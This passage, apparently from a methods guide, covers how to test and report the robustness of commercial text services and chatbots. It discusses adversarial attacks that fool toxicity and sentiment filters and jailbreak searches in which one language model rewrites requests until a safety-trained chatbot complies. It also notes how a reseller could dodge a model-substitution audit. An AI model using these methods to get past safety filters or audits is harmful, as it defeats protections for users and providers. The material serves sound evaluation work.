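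A measured attack success rate is only a lower limit on what the best possible attack could achieve. If a tester fools service A on 60% of texts and service B on 40%, B may still be the weaker service, because a better search might raise its rate above A's. The evidence that A is weaker becomes stronger if several different attacks all succeed more often against A than against B.

Which of two services has the higher attack success rate can depend on the attack. In tests of Alibaba's and Google's sentiment services, inputs crafted on surrogate models succeeded more often against Google, while the best direct searches succeeded more often against Alibaba.

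An attack can also be too strong for a useful comparison. TextBugger fooled both Amazon and Microsoft every time, so its success rate doesn't show which is more robust. Kaur makes a related point about attacks that fail. If an attack succeeds on 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a failure divides the odds that a system is weak by nine. If it succeeds on 85% of strong systems instead, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. A tester can make a strong attack more informative by tightening the limits on edits or queries until the services' results differ.

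### Success against effort

Any fixed limit on effort is partly arbitrary, and the choice can determine which service appears more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plotted the share of successful attacks against the average computation used. They ran three attacks on chatbots with public weights, allowing up to ten steps per request. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations for one pass through a model as 2NL, where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens.

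Which of two models appears more robust can depend on how much computation the attacker uses. One attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded within ten steps on 98% of requests to Qwen3-4B and on 75% of requests to a version with extra safety training. With little computation, however, the original model was harder to break, so a small test would have ranked the two in the opposite order. All the success rates depend on a single judge model, so its errors may have shifted some of them.

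Computation is a poor measure of the effort needed to attack a commercial service, because the provider runs the model. It also makes large models look robust simply because each query takes more operations. Under an attack that uses gradients, breaking half the requests took 20 times as much computation for a 7-billion-weight model as for one about a fifteenth of its size, and much of that increase comes from the size itself. For an outside test, it would be better to plot the success rate against the number of queries or the money spent. A tester who records the query at which each text first fooled the service can draw the whole curve without sending more queries.

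The success curve of a surrogate attack has a different shape. If the tester trains the surrogate on the service's outputs, the success rate stays at zero until the tester has made the training queries, and then it can rise quickly. It may also level off early. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack inputs on a small Qwen model and tried them on a larger one, which they treated as a closed service. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model but only 15% of requests to the larger one. The curve for the larger model had flattened before the tenth step, so more work on the same surrogate would probably not have helped.

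If one service has a lower attack success rate than another at every budget tested, the comparison does not depend on which of those budgets the tester chooses as the limit. If the order changes with the budget, the comparison depends on how much effort an attacker is likely to make.

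## What a report must state, shown on the cases

Readers can check a comparison of two services only if the report states the test conditions. The table lists six tests of live services. Query counts marked "calculated" are derived from the sample sizes.

| | Hosseini and colleagues | Li and colleagues (TextBugger) | Gil and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Pajola and Conti | Forum test of Google Translate |
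|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2017 | Published December 2018 | Published April 2019 | April 2020 | Published April 2021 | 7 February 2026 |
| Task | Toxicity | Sentiment, toxicity | Toxicity | Translation | Sentiment, toxicity, translation, tone, personality | Translation |
| Service revealed | Score | Score | Score | Text | Scores, text or lists | Text |
| Queries | Not stated | Not stated | At least 272 (calculated) | About 4.5 million per service, plus the attacks | About 3,300 for most services (calculated) | Not stated |
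| Surrogate | None | None in the main test | Trained on public labels | Trained on the service's translations | None | None |
| Sample | 9 phrases | Not stated per service | 136 comments | 200 sentences | 1,094 tweets | Not stated |
| Denominator | No rate | Not stated | The 136 comments | By definition, attacks that fooled the copy; by the figures, all 200 | No success rate | No rate |
| Control | Random misspellings, not counted | Random edits, on the team's own models | Random edits, on the surrogate | Random tokens (Systran), public-data surrogate (Google) | Unaltered tweets | Other wordings and languages |
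| Human check | None reported | 500 altered texts | 150 sentences, using another version of the attack | None reported for flips | None reported | The tester read the replies |
| Provider told | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No |

All six tests used access that an ordinary user could get, and all found failures. They differ most in how they measured success. Four of them included Perspective's toxicity score, but their results do not show whether it became more robust between 2017 and 2021. One reports hand-picked successes, two report success rates and one reports median scores, all for different comments and edits.

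Better reporting could have made the results more comparable. If Pajola and Conti had published each tweet's score before and after the edits, readers could apply any threshold and calculate a success rate. The comments and edits would still differ, but readers could at least compare the same kind of figure.

### A reporting list

The gaps in these tests suggest ten things that a report should contain.

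1. Name the endpoint (the address or product that received the requests), its version or mode, the region, the settings and the dates of testing. Google Translate answered questions in Advanced mode but not in Classic mode. For services that return scores, the settings include the threshold, which studies using Perspective often left out, according to Hartmann and colleagues.
2. Say where the texts came from and how many remained at each step. IBM's Tone Analyzer found no emotion in 322 of the 1,094 original tweets, so Pajola and Conti excluded them. The 40% of tweets that their edits did not affect on this service is therefore a share of 772.
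3. State the permitted edits, the number of attempts per text and the rule for stopping. A limit of five edits per review could have changed TextBugger's comparison of IBM with Amazon.
4. Give accuracy on unaltered texts beside accuracy under attack, with counts as well as percentages. Attack success rate and accuracy under attack put different services first in TextBugger's toxicity test. Counts would also have settled which denominator Wallace and colleagues used.
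5. Report all queries and all money spent, including the cost of training a surrogate. Li and colleagues reported times but no query counts. A price also needs the method of access, because the free and paid routes to Wallace and colleagues' Google data would have differed in cost more than a thousandfold.
6. Describe the surrogate's training data and its fidelity, on altered texts as well as ordinary ones. Similarity on ordinary news did not predict which translation copy's attacks would transfer best.
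7. Run a control on every service. The random tokens in the Systran test showed how much damage meaningless additions do by themselves. TextBugger's random edits fooled the team's own models at most 2.7% of the time, but that says little about the services. DeepWordBug, which chooses edits at random but aims them at important words, succeeded on 9.5% of attempts against TheySay and 79.6% against ParallelDots.
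8. Have people check the successful inputs for each service separately. Gil and colleagues' annotators did not judge the comments that had fooled Perspective.
9. Send both the original and the altered texts more than once. One question in the Google Translate test got an answer only about half the time.
10. Save every text sent and every reply, with the time. Pajola and Conti's program picks invisible characters at random, so running it again may produce different tweets.

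A tester can save all the inputs but delay publishing those that still work. The tester can also note when the provider learned of them, since a later failure to reproduce the result may mean that the provider fixed the fault.

### Services that change

In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) recorded how often commercial services change. They sent 21 standard collections of texts, images and sound recordings to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and others, then sent them again in later years. The record covers 2020 to 2022 and contains 1,761,417 predictions, most with a confidence score. They sent each collection to three services, and performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 pairs of service and collection.

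The share that changed varied by task. All the speech services changed considerably. Google's and Baidu's sentiment services kept the same accuracy, to a tenth of a percentage point, on all four review collections, while Amazon's changed on all four. So a tester could not have assumed that two competing services were equally stable.

Accuracy can hide most of a change. On IMDB film reviews, Amazon's accuracy was 79.1% in 2020, 78.0% in 2021 and 78.1% in 2022. Chen and colleagues also calculated the prediction overlap between two dates:

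prediction overlap = texts with the same label on both dates / all texts

For Amazon on IMDB, the overlap averaged 88.6% over the three pairs of years. If the labels stayed the same from 2021 to 2022, as the accuracy suggests, the overlap between 2020 and either later year was about 82.9%, because (82.9 + 82.9 + 100) / 3 = 88.6. About 17% of the labels would then have changed between 2020 and 2021. With two possible labels, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one, so a net loss of 1.1 points in accuracy would mean about 9% of the reviews became wrong and 8% became right. Since testers usually attack only texts that the service first labels correctly, about a sixth of the reviews would have entered or left the test.

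A service's confidence scores can change even when its labels do not. On one collection of spoken digits, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% between 2020 and 2021, although its accuracy fell slightly. A similar shift in a text service would alter the results of any attack that uses a fixed confidence threshold.

Chen and colleagues usually queried the services a year or more apart, so their data can't show when a service changed. Over one shorter interval, from March to August 2022, the accuracy of IBM's service for finding names fell from 50% to 45% on one collection. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which reused the data, found one service's 2022 predictions missing for a collection of faces. It also excluded a speech collection because some identifiers appeared twice with different predictions from the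 same service and period. Each saved reply therefore needs a unique identifier as well as a time.

A tester can detect changes during a test by sending the same anchor texts to each service at the start, at intervals and at the end. The anchors should include ordinary texts and some older adversarial inputs, because an update may affect only one kind. If an update changes 2% of labels, there is a 98% chance that at least one label in a set of 200 anchors will change. Random variation can also change labels, so the tester has to compare the changes between dates with those between repeats on the same day.

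Alternating requests between the two services prevents one from receiving all its texts before an update and the other from receiving all its texts after it. If the anchors reveal a change, the tester should report the results before and after it separately. The tester also has to get new labels for the remaining original texts and restart any unfinished search. A surrogate trained earlier still imitates the old version, so the tester has to measure its fidelity again. A provider can spare testers much of this work by offering fixed versions, which Hartmann and colleagues want from any successor to Perspective.

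Someone who repeats the study later should send the saved inputs and also run a new search. If the saved inputs no longer cause failures, the provider may have fixed only those failures.

### Does the endpoint serve the claimed model?

Some customers reach language models through resellers, who could save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one advertised. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this by asking about numerical facts. The facts must be obscure enough that different models give different answers, but not so obscure that the advertised model's answer varies. Wrong answers are also useful, provided that the advertised model repeats them.

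The tester first collects such questions and answers through the developer's official endpoint, then asks the questions there again to measure how often the real model contradicts its earlier answers. The tester uses this to calculate an upper 99% confidence limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement. The tester then puts the same questions to the reseller and uses a binomial test to check whether the reseller's disagreement rate is significantly above that limit.

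For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method kept 224 questions, and the official endpoint gave conflicting answers to 1.3% of them. The upper limit is about 4.4%. One reseller's answers differed on 5.4% of the questions, which was not significantly above the limit, so the reseller passed. Another's differed on 13.4%, and the test flagged it.

Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, based on those 16 checks and the method for tests without failures. Another 28 checks in September 2026 also raised no false alarms, which lowers the limit to about 7% if all 44 checks were independent. The most expensive check, on GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation.

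Detection becomes harder if the reseller replaces the model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached a 95% detection rate when 15 to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22 to 55% to a model of the same class. A reseller who diverted a tenth of the requests would often go undetected.

In a field test of six resale platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Fang and colleagues mark two of the seven as close to the threshold, so the evidence is strong for only five. A clear flag shows only that an endpoint's answers differ from the official ones, and finding the cause takes further evidence. A reseller who recognises the test questions could also avoid being flagged by sending only those questions to the real model.

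The method depends on an official endpoint that the tester trusts, so it can't establish which model the developer is running there. It also needs a model that answers factual questions. For a sentiment scorer or a translator, anchor texts can reveal a change but can't identify the model.

### What existing guidance leaves out

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains a checklist for people who build defences and test them with full access to the model. Much of it also applies to services whose model is hidden. The checklist includes a precise threat model, accuracy on unaltered inputs, several different attacks, a transfer attack and all the settings used. Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

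Carlini and colleagues recommend that a tester who tries several attacks report the share of inputs on which at least one succeeds, which would improve many tests of commercial services. Suppose a direct search fools a service on 30 of 100 reviews, a surrogate attack also fools it on 30, and ten reviews appear in both groups. Together the attacks fool the service on 50 reviews, but a reader given only the two 30% rates could not work that out. If the service is paid, the report should then also give the total number of queries for both attacks.

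Other items need adapting. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of search steps to see whether the success rate still rises. An outsider can double the query budget instead, though this also doubles the bill. The search on Jev would have failed this check, because it was still finding new failures when it reached its limit.

They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per input. For 200 texts, that is two million requests, which would have cost about $500 on Google's sentiment service at the price Chen and colleagues recorded in 2022. A smaller control is more realistic, but it should use as many attempts per text as the attack.

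Without access to the model itself, an outsider can't confirm that attacks using its gradients work better than attacks without them, or publish the model for others to examine. Carlini and colleagues say their advice applies only to tests with full access. Their checklist doesn't include the region, the dates, the money spent, or a check that the model stayed the same throughout. Those details matter little to researchers who keep a fixed model on their own computers.

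The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* standardises terms, which can make reports easier to understand, but is not a template for test reports. A tester who follows Chouldechova and colleagues' framework for comparisons still has to add a full count of the queries and evidence that each hidden service stayed the same.

### The list filled in

Suppose a tester compares two invented sentiment services, Alder and Birch, using 500 film reviews that three human readers labelled the same way. For each review, the tester uses a public surrogate model to search for one altered version, then sends that version to both services whether or not it changed the surrogate's label. Both services return only "positive" or "negative". The tester sends every text three times and uses the majority label.

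| Item | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint and region | Version 4, Frankfurt | No version given, Dublin |
| Dates and settings | 2–6 November 2026, English, default settings | Same |
| Texts | 500 film reviews, none excluded | Same |
| Permitted edits | Up to three misspelled words, one altered version per review | Same |
| Correct on unaltered reviews | 460 of 500 (92.0%) | 440 of 500 (88.0%) |
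| Attack success rate | 71 of 460 (15.4%) | 112 of 440 (25.5%) |
| Accuracy under attack | 389 of 500 (77.8%) | 328 of 500 (65.6%) |
| Success on the 420 reviews both first got right | 63 (15.0%) | 105 (25.0%) |
| Random misspellings, same 420 reviews | 7 (1.7%) | 10 (2.4%) |
| Queries and cost | 5,100, $5.10 | 5,100, $2.55 |
| Surrogate | Public model, trained on neither service | Same |
| Surrogate's agreement, unaltered reviews | 88.4% | 87.2% |
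| Surrogate's agreement, altered reviews | 41.0% | 53.0% |
| Apparent successes rejected by readers | 14 of 85 | 19 of 131 |
| Unaltered reviews with differing labels in three tries | 6 of 500 | 9 of 500 |
| Anchor labels changed from start to end | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Saved record | All texts, replies and times | Same |

Each service received 5,100 queries: 1,500 each for the original reviews, the altered reviews and the random misspellings, and 600 for the 200 anchors, which were sent at the start, middle and end. One anchor changed on Birch, which is no more than the tester would expect from the repeats.

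The fairest comparison uses the 420 reviews that both services first labelled correctly. The attack succeeded against only Alder on 23 of these, only Birch on 65 and both on 40. Because both services received the same reviews, the tester can calculate the interval for the difference from the 88 reviews on which only one service failed. The attack's success rate is 10 percentage points higher against Birch, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 14 points.

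The surrogate agreed with the two services about equally often on unaltered reviews, but more often with Birch on altered ones. Birch may be less robust in general, or it may share more weaknesses with this particular surrogate. The numbers therefore permit this conclusion:

Between 2 and 6 November 2026, misspellings found using one public surrogate model made Birch mislabel 25% and Alder 15% of the 420 film reviews that both had originally labelled correctly, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 14). The test does not show which service would better resist an attack adapted to it, or how either would perform on other kinds of text or after an update.
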